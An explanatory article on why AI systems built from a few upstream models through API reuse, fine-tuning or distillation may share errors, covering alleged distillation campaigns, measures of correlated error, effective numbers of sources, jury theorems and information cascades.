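# Correlated errors among AI systems derived from a few upstream models

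## How many AI systems come to derive from a few models

Correlated error among AI systems is the tendency of two or more systems to be wrong on the same questions, and often in the same way, more than chance would produce. People commonly check one source against another and take agreement as evidence that both are right. Agreement between AI systems may be weaker evidence than it looks, because developers build many systems on a small number of leading models, by renting those models, adapting them or training new ones on the text they produce. A mistake in one leading model could therefore turn up in many products that seem unrelated. Economists have studied a comparable pattern among people, the information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices and stop acting on their own information.

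### Language models, training and distillation

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The V3 model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has 671 billion of them, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

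Models are trained in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token across a very large body of text, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. The weights come to encode much of the grammar and factual content of that text, along with some of its errors. Post-training then turns this base model into one that answers questions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on worked examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

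The worked examples can also come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed that this can let a speech recogniser learn from much less data. When trained on 3% of the data with only the correct labels, the recogniser got 44.5% of test frames (short slices of audio) right. It reached 57.0% when the same 3% came with the probabilities that a teacher trained on all the data assigned to every possible label, close to the 58.9% that the full data set produced. Developers of language models often train the student on the teacher's written answers instead, which anyone who can put questions to the teacher can collect.

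An upstream model is one whose outputs or weights are used to build other AI systems, called derived systems. A model's lineage is the record of which models and data it came from.

### Four routes from one model to many systems

The simplest way to derive an AI system from another firm's model involves no training. A company writes an app that sends the user's text to the model over the internet and shows the reply under its own name. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, describes an extreme case. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks of April 2026, and Claude wrote what the personas said. Users can also be wrong about whose model they are using. In the same report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese maker of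 the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. When two products call the same model, only their instructions, the documents they add and the randomness in how the model picks tokens make their answers differ.

Models fine-tuned from open weights are the easiest derived systems for outsiders to count. Some developers publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and train further. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, tags each model with its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants, and models in the same family resembled each other significantly.

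Adaptations of open language models increasingly start from a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the adaptations that other developers built on them. The share of new adaptations that started from Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share for Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. These shares measure uploads rather than use, so an adaptation with six downloads counts as much as a popular one. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to a choice of models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi models together handled 58% of the open-model traffic in January 2026. Qwen is also a family of many models, with 66 in the Qwen3 generation alone.

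*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) took a wider count, covering 851,000 models of every kind on Hugging Face, including image generators. It found that concentration fell for most of the period. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads. Since then, the share going to developers outside the top 20 has risen from a fifth to more than half, even when adapted models are credited to the maker of their base model. Both studies can be right, since language models may have one dominant parent even if open models as a whole have many makers. Longpre and colleagues, whose data end in August 2025, also saw signs of a new consolidation around DeepSeek and Qwen.

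Distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights. Much of it is lawful and routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that leading laboratories distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek used the outputs of R1, a model it trained to reason at length before answering, to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which it released publicly. Each of these students has two upstream models, one that supplied its weights and one that supplied the answers it learned from. A family tree based on weights shows only the first. R1 itself relied heavily on other DeepSeek models. An earlier version generated reasoning for it, and V3 rewrote some of that text and graded some of the answers. For most of the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question and kept only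 the correct ones, so a developer who can check answers can stop some of a teacher's mistakes from reaching the student.

Finally, a model can come to derive from another without anyone deciding that it should. Models write text, people post it, and developers collect it from the web for the next round of pretraining. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that models write for use in training). But it adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

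Outsiders can seldom reconstruct a model's full lineage, and even whether two models share weights can be disputed. In July 2025 Huawei's research lab denied that one of its Pangu models had copied elements of Qwen, a day after a group named HonestAGI posted a paper on the subject, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires its data, but credited the company with describing where its synthetic data came from.

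### The scale of distillation between companies

Public information about distillation between companies comes mostly from accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that a June letter from Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators with ties to Alibaba. Anthropic published far larger figures in September.

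| Accused firm | Its models | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Kimi | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 and others | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the firms, and Alibaba's row overlaps in time with the June letter. Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu, according to Anthropic, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers.

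The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint US advisory the same month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They describe distillation as the core of these firms' development strategy and say the firms took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

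The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and their list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, too late to have been used to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later releases that kept the V3 name, such as V3.2, but they name none, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could still have been used. The list is therefore of little use as evidence of which models a particular DeepSeek model was derived from.

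The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and its February post uses the campaigns to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. The post describes its grounds, including network addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases corroboration from industry partners. But in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, an American policy group that shares the concern about Chinese distillation, labels the February and June counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

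The replies have been general or partial. On 27 July, before the September figures, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to American claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. It said that the accusations lacked evidence and reflected a double standard, since many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence about Kimi K3. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June or, according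 to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), in September. Who was in the right matters little for the question of shared errors. If the ministry is correct that copying runs in both directions, the two sides' models share more ancestry than the American account implies.

Nobody has published what share of any of these models' training data came from distillation, and a share by volume could mislead anyway. The fine-tuning set that DeepSeek describes for R1 has about 805,000 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.03% of the text on which the firm pretrained V3, yet it did much to shape how R1 answers. The "billions of tokens" in the agencies' advisory would likewise be a tiny fraction of a pretraining set but could still make up most of a post-training set. As SCSP acknowledges, test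 scores also cannot separate a firm's own progress from gains due to distillation.

### The claim in five steps

The argument that derivation makes a society's sources less reliable than they appear has five steps, and it needs all of them.

1. Many systems derive from few models.
2. Derivation passes on errors. A derived system has to repeat its upstream model's mistakes, and not merely take over its skills or its tone.
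3. This adds correlation beyond what shared data already causes. Two models with no contact at all may have learned from the same web pages, and that common cause could make them err alike with no copying between them.
4. The errors reach sources that people take for independent. Two chatbots that openly run on the same model mislead nobody about how many opinions they represent; an encyclopedia, a newspaper and a medical adviser that all lean on it might.
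5. The harm outweighs the gain in accuracy. A student can be right far more often than it would have been without its teacher, and sources that seldom err, but err together, may serve people better than sources that err often and separately.

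## What correlated error is and how it weakens agreement

When two sources answer the same set of questions, each of which has a correct answer, their error rates e₁ and e₂ are the shares of questions they get wrong. If their errors are independent, both sources are wrong on a share e₁ × e₂ of the questions. If both are wrong more often than that, their errors are correlated. For example, two sources with error rates of 20% would both be wrong on 4% of the questions if their errors were independent, so their errors are correlated if both are wrong on 12%.

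The correlation coefficient r expresses how strongly they do:

r = (share both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The coefficient is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two sources that are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the example it is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. When a question has several wrong answers, two sources that are both wrong may or may not choose the same one. The coefficient does not measure this, but some of the measures below were designed to. On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are both wrong always give the same answer.

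### Error rates, agreement and homogeneity

Correlated error is a different problem from a high error rate. If two sources are each wrong on 40% of yes-or-no questions, independently, they are both wrong on 16% of them. When they agree, their answer is right 69% of the time, up from 60% for either alone. Two sources that are wrong on the same 10% of questions fail together less often, but their errors are perfectly correlated. They always agree, so consulting the second source leaves the chance of a right answer at 90%.

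Agreement alone is also a poor measure of correlated error, because accurate sources often agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy will agree on at least 25%. The same problem arises with models that grade answers as acceptable or not. Competent graders mostly accept good answers and reject bad ones, so their verdicts are correlated across the whole set even if their mistakes are not. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by computing the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

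Homogeneity is similarity of outputs, whether they are right, wrong or matters of taste. Two chatbots may share a cheerful tone and recommend the same novel without either being mistaken. Chatbots with very different styles may still give the same wrong date for a battle. Shared error is harder to tell from shared opinion when a task has no clear right answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and treated human ratings as the truth, while noting that such judgements are subjective. In a study like that, an "error" is a rating that differs from the human raters', so an opinion that models share counts as a shared mistake if the raters disagree with it.

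Copying, shared training data, and differences in question difficulty can all produce correlated errors, so a correlation alone does not identify the cause. For example, if half the questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 35% error rate, two sources that err independently within each half will both be wrong on 6.25% of all questions. That gives r = 0.14, whereas errors that were independent across all questions would coincide on only 4%.

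Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models make the same errors only because some questions are harder than others. He grouped questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, then randomly shuffled each model's errors within each group. This preserved each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between models. If the original errors overlap more than the shuffled ones, something besides error rates and difficulty must explain the excess, at least if human disagreement is a good guide to what models find hard.

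Whether to adjust for question difficulty when measuring correlated error depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how far to trust five chatbots that agree should count shared errors from every cause, because a shared wrong answer is just as misleading when the question was hard as when the mistake was copied. To measure how much distillation adds to the correlation, a researcher first has to remove the effects of other causes, including difficulty.

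### The effective number of sources

The effective number of sources is how many fully independent sources would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. It follows from the variance of an average. Give each of n sources an error score of 1 on the questions it gets wrong and 0 on the others. Suppose that every score has the same variance v, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation r, so that each pair's covariance is rv. The average score on a question is the share of sources that are wrong. Its variance adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

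variance of the average = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent sources the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) carries out this derivation for yes-or-no votes. The variance measures how much the share of wrong sources varies from one question to the next. In a large group of independent sources, that share stays close to the error rate, so if the error rate is below half, the correct sources outnumber the wrong ones on nearly every question. When errors are correlated, almost no sources are wrong on some questions and almost all are wrong on others.

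| Number of sources | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The bottom row is 1/r because, as n grows, the (n − 1)r in the denominator outweighs the 1 and the fraction approaches n/(nr). At r = 0.2, no number of sources can supply more information than five independent ones would. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources that supply numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

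Correlations are rarely equal across all pairs of real sources. The formula still gives the variance of a plain average if r is the mean over all pairs and the error rates are equal, but a plain average may be a poor way to combine the sources. For example, if three of five equally accurate sources are exact copies of one another and the other two are independent, the mean correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3. A reader who knew which sources were copies could count those three as one vote and have three independent sources rather than an effective 2.3.

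An effective number describes the uncertainty in an average. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) add in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. An effective number of 3.5 for ten models also doesn't mean that three or four of the ten could replace the rest.

### The jury theorem with dependent voters

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is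 right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 94.2% of the time, and in a group of nine, 98.0%. In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles near 80%, far above the half that a majority needs.

According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016), Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority still approaches certainty when voters are correlated, if the average correlation between them is small enough. Pivato extended this to many other voting rules, provided the average correlation becomes small as the group grows. A group of AI systems may well fail that condition if it grows by adding systems derived from the same few models, since each new system shares the existing correlation.

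A correlation that stays fixed does not always spoil the result, however. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows a private judgement. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², because two votes are tied together only if both voters copy. Suppose everyone is right 80% of the time and π is 0.3, which makes the correlation 0.09. When the leader is wrong, each voter is still right with probability 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the majority in a large enough group is almost certainly right. If π is 0.5, each voter's probability of being right when the leader is wrong drops to 40%. The majority then tends to be wrong whenever the leader is, and even an enormous group is right only as often as the leader, 80% of the time. The threshold between these two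 outcomes is π = 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14.

Whether a larger group can eliminate error depends on whether the shared influence is ever strong enough to make most members wrong at once. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that, even when jurors do not copy anyone, the chance of a correct verdict converges to the chance that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. It may therefore be impossible for a jury of any size to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for committees of language models. In its model, a single common factor drives the dependence between members, and any positive dependence leaves a chance of error that adding members cannot remove.

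### Five sources and one upstream answer

Suppose five sources answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on 0.2⁵ of the questions, or 0.03%, and all five are right on 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that on half of the questions all five repeat the answer of one upstream model, which is also wrong 20% of the time. On the other half they work independently as before. Each source is still right 80% of the time, so anyone who tested them one by one would notice no change. But all five are now wrong on 10% of the questions, nearly always because they copied a mistake. All five are right on 56.4%. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 85% of the time (56.4/66.4), which is only a little better than asking one source. Unanimous answers are also twice as common as before,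 though users have less reason to trust them.

In the example, copying always produces unanimity, so any disagreement is a sign that the sources worked separately. A four-to-one majority is right 98.5% of the time, which makes it better evidence than a unanimous vote. Real copying is unlikely to be so clear-cut, but dissent can still be reassuring if it makes wholesale copying less likely.

Correlated error also weakens majority voting, though less. The majority of the five is right 87.1% of the time, down from 94.2%. Adding more sources of the same kind can raise this to 90% at most, because more votes can't correct the 10% of questions on which every source repeats a wrong answer.

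If the upstream model is wrong only 5% of the time, each source's accuracy rises to 87.5%, and the majority is right 94.6% of the time, slightly more often than if the sources were independent. But a unanimous answer is right 96.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% for independent sources. Copying from a good model can therefore improve the answers while making agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

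In the original version, with the upstream model wrong 20% of the time, the correlation between any two sources' errors is 0.5 and the effective number of sources is 1.7. Those two figures don't determine how often all five sources are wrong together. Karge's opinion-leader model also gives a correlation of 0.5 if each source decides separately whether to copy and copies on about 71% of the questions. The sources then copy more often but seldom all at once, so all five are wrong on 5.3% of the questions, about half as many as in the original version, and a unanimous answer is right 92% of the time.

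Hossain and colleagues found that the pattern of shared errors also matters in practice. The measured correlation rose when they made many models fail on the same examples, but it could fall when they concentrated errors in a smaller group of models, even as majority decisions became less reliable. When the nine models that Kohli tested all agreed on a question, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

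### Measures of shared error

*Agreement when both are wrong* is how often two models give the same answer to questions they both get wrong. Kim and colleagues compare it with the rate expected from random guessing among the wrong options, which is 1/(k − 1) for a question with k options. That rate is one third for four options, and 0.127 for one of their question sets, where most questions have ten. The measure leaves out every question that either model gets right, so high accuracy can't inflate it the way it inflates plain agreement. But it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, and it is always 100% on yes-or-no questions.

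The random baseline can also make models look more closely linked than they are, because it assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some attract more mistakes than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistaken answers and the others 15% each, two unconnected models will agree on 53.5% of their joint mistakes, not 33.3%. Agreement above the baseline may thus reflect how tempting one wrong option is as much as any link between the models.

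For ratings, which can be off by different amounts, Kim and colleagues use the *correlation of residuals*. A residual is the model's rating minus the human one, and the measure is the correlation between two models' residuals across all the items. It misses any bias of constant size, so it would not rise if both models scored every applicant one point too high. Errors in the human ratings inflate it, because the same human rating enters both residuals and a wrong one makes both models appear to err in the same direction. If human and model ratings are equally noisy, two models with independent errors will show a correlation of 0.5.

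The correlation of right-or-wrong scores, the r defined at the start, can understate how much error a derived system has inherited, because it can reach 1 only if the two systems have equal error rates. If a teacher is wrong on 10% of questions, and its student repeats all of those mistakes and adds enough of its own to be wrong on 40%, r is only 0.41.

*CAPA*, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, is the measure that Goel and colleagues devised for multiple-choice questions. It builds on an earlier one, error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and adjusts for how often their accuracies would produce this by chance. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. CAPA compares the answers themselves and uses the probability that each model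 gives to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add the products for each question and average over the questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each picked options at random according to its own probabilities. For chance agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Then

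chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a negative score means they agree less often. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions of two options each. The first model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the options of the first question, and 0.8 and 0.2 to those of the second. The second model assigns 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The first option is correct on the first question, and the second option is correct on the second. Observed agreement is 0.61, chance agreement is about 0.51, and CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models give the higher probability to the right option on the first question and to the wrong option on the second.

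CAPA also has limits. Its chance term assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong options raise this score too. The score depends on confidence, so a model that divides its probability among several options scores below 1 even against an exact copy of itself. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can assign 1 to its chosen answer and 0 to the rest, but this loses the information about confidence. Goel and colleagues also describe a version for short answers that a program can match against a reference, but they leave free text, which is how most people use these models, to future work.

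The last measure is the *probability that all models fail together*, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) calls conjunctive error. It is calculated as the share of questions that all k models get wrong. It suits situations where one correct decision is enough, such as when a qualified applicant needs only one of several employers to say yes. It misses cases where most but not all models fail, which are enough to defeat a majority vote. It also reflects both the models' accuracy and the dependence between their errors, so it needs to be compared with the product of their separate error rates.

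The table below shows the value of each measure for the five sources above when the upstream model is wrong 20% of the time. The first four rows apply to any pair of sources, and the CAPA calculation treats each answer as certain.

| Measure | Independent sources | Copying on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 68% | 84% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong scores | 0 | 0.5 |
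| CAPA | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability that all five fail together | 0.03% | 10% |

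## Information cascades, and how copying a model differs from one

Copying makes agreement weaker evidence, but it is often sensible for each person. Someone who sees two colleagues choose the same treatment can infer that each had some reason for it, and may do better by following them than by trusting a hunch. Two papers from 1992 showed that when everyone reasons this way, a large group can settle on the wrong choice even though its members together know enough to get it right. The papers are Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), and the second gave the information cascade its name.

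### The model step by step

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new kind of seed. The seed is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and each farmer wants only to choose correctly. Each has a private signal, such as the result of a small trial plot, that is correct 70% of the time. Given the seed's true quality, the farmers' signals are independent of one another. Each farmer sees the earlier farmers' choices but not their signals.

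1. The first farmer follows her signal, so her choice reveals it.
2. The second farmer does the same as the first if his signal agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, he has two equally strong pieces of evidence that cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third farmer is in the same position as the first. If both planted the seed, she plants it too, even if her own trial went badly.

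Bayes' rule explains the third farmer's choice. If the seed is good, the first two both plant it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 59.5%. The second term covers a good trial followed by a bad one and a coin toss. If the seed is bad, the same sum with 0.7 and 0.3 exchanged gives 19.5%. A bad result on the third plot has a probability of 30% if the seed is good and 70% if it is bad. The chance that the seed is good, given two plantings and one bad trial, is therefore

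0.595 × 0.3 / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.567

Planting is still the better bet. But she would have planted whatever her trial showed, so the fourth farmer learns nothing new from her choice. He faces the same evidence as she did and also plants, as does everyone after him.

A cascade can also start in the wrong direction, though less often. If the seed is good, the first two farmers start a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process starts again with the next two. A wrong cascade eventually forms with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. The chance that ten farmers pass without any cascade is only 0.21⁵, or 0.04%. For signals that are right with probability p, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch derive

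probability of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

| Accuracy of each signal | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 25 independent signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 15.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | under 0.001% |

If 101 signals were each 70% accurate, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. The farmers' trial plots contain that information, but most of the results never reach anyone else. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that watching others' choices adds less than half as much accuracy as sharing the signals would, however good the signals are. When signals are 70% accurate, watching others adds 5.3 of a possible 30 percentage points.

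Banerjee's model, which the 2021 survey also describes, reaches a similar result in a different way. People look for one correct number between 0 and 1, and a near miss is worth much less than an exact match. Some have no information. Others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. When someone picks 0.37, that number has a real chance of being correct, while 0.38 has almost none. Later people therefore gain nothing by adjusting the number towards their own beliefs, and they may all settle on 0.37 even if it is wrong.

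A slightly better-informed first mover can make matters worse. If the first farmer's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second farmer copies her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everybody else. All their choices then depend on one trial plot and are right 71% of the time, down from 75.3%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like her fashion leaders. A much better-informed leader does help, since followers of someone who is right 95% of the time are right just as often. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of the most senior.

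### When learning continues, and why cascades are fragile

Cascades need choices that are coarse compared with the beliefs behind them. If farmers could plant any fraction of their land and chose it to match their exact degree of belief, each choice would reveal the signal behind it and learning would continue. Adding a few more options may not be enough. In one example from the survey, people choose among evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, the truth is 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between choice and truth. If signals are right 70% of the time and the only options are 0, ½ and 1, the first person picks ½ whatever the signal, because its expected penalty is 0.25 rather than 0.3. That choice reveals nothing, so everyone else picks ½ too. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. If signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no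 better than three.

Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that people in this kind of sequence eventually learn the truth if and only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. If there is a limit on their strength, the evidence from earlier choices can outweigh even the strongest signal. Without a limit, someone will eventually have good reason to defy the crowd, so each decision to follow it still carries a little information. Learning may take a very long time, though, and if signals cost even a little to obtain, people eventually stop gathering them, however strong they might have been.

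A cascade is also easy to break, because later followers add no evidence to the first few choices. After two farmers have planted, the probability that the seed is good is 75.3%, and it stays there however many more follow. Suppose an agricultural college then publishes one unfavourable trial, no more reliable than a farmer's own. The probability drops to 56.7%. A farmer whose own plot also failed would put it at 35.9% and refuse to plant, so private signals affect choices again. Even a published trial that was right just 57% of the time would break the cascade.

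Repeated public information makes the correct outcome more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate this for 1,000 people whose private signals are each right 75% of the time. The chance of ending in the correct cascade rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one public signal over the whole sequence, and to 98% with ten. They also cite a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a hybrid corn went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. That may have been a cascade, but the figures would be the same whether growers copied their neighbours or were impressed by a threefold yield.

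### Cascades in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter knows everyone's private signal. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Anderson and Holt's 1997 experiment was the first to document cascades. The experimenters chose at random between an urn with two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and an urn with one *a* and two *b* balls. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. A correct guess earned two dollars. Everyone heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball, which pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time. In the basic design, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made them possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

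Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports, which also produced substantial cascades. Such rewards are a separate reason to herd, and cascade theory does not depend on them.

People follow their own signals more than the theory assumes. A 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker, summarised in *Learning Through Imitation*, found that participants did so more often than was best for them. Later experiments found a weaker tendency, and one detected it only when a person's signal conflicted with the earlier choices. This tendency can help the group. If farmers who faced a tie always trusted their own trial plots instead of tossing a coin, a wrong cascade would form 15.5% of the time instead of 24.7%, because the first two choices would always reveal both farmers' signals.

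### Where the analogy with distillation breaks down

Sources may agree because of a cascade, a common cause, or inheritance, in which an AI system takes on the answers of the model it was built from. The answers can look identical in all three cases, but each case calls for a different fix.

| | Cascade | Common cause | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for agreement | Earlier choices outweigh each person's own evidence | The sources learned from the same material | One source supplied the other's weights or training examples |
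| Independent evidence | Exists but goes unused | Is smaller than it looks from the start | May never have existed |
| If history ran again | The group might settle on the opposite answer | The same errors would probably return | The errors would change with the teacher |
| Effect of a public correction | Can end the cascade at once | Little, until developers change the data and retrain | Little, until the derived system's own developer acts |

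A farmer in the cascade model weighs the evidence and chooses to follow others. A student model makes no such choice, because the training algorithm adjusts its weights until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Developers do choose which upstream model to use, and they could well be in a cascade when they do. They see download counts and rankings but seldom the tests behind other firms' decisions. The 2021 survey reports that downloads of free software on the website CNET dropped steeply as a program's popularity rank fell, and that researchers found evidence favouring a cascade over several other explanations. The many new adaptations of Qwen models might partly reflect the same process, but they might equally reflect good models, permissive licences and convenient tools.

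A student model also receives far more than a bare choice. In Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's speech experiment, training on the teacher's probabilities for every label helped the student a great deal. A farmer who knew how sure each predecessor had been could tell a decision based on two good trials from one based on a coin toss. Distillation should therefore lose less information than a cascade. Training on written answers probably loses more than training on probabilities, since a model may state a doubtful fact in the same tone as a certain one. A developer can recover some of the teacher's uncertainty by asking it the same question many times and seeing how much the answers vary. But when the teacher is confident and wrong, neither its probabilities nor its repeated answers will reveal the mistake to the student.

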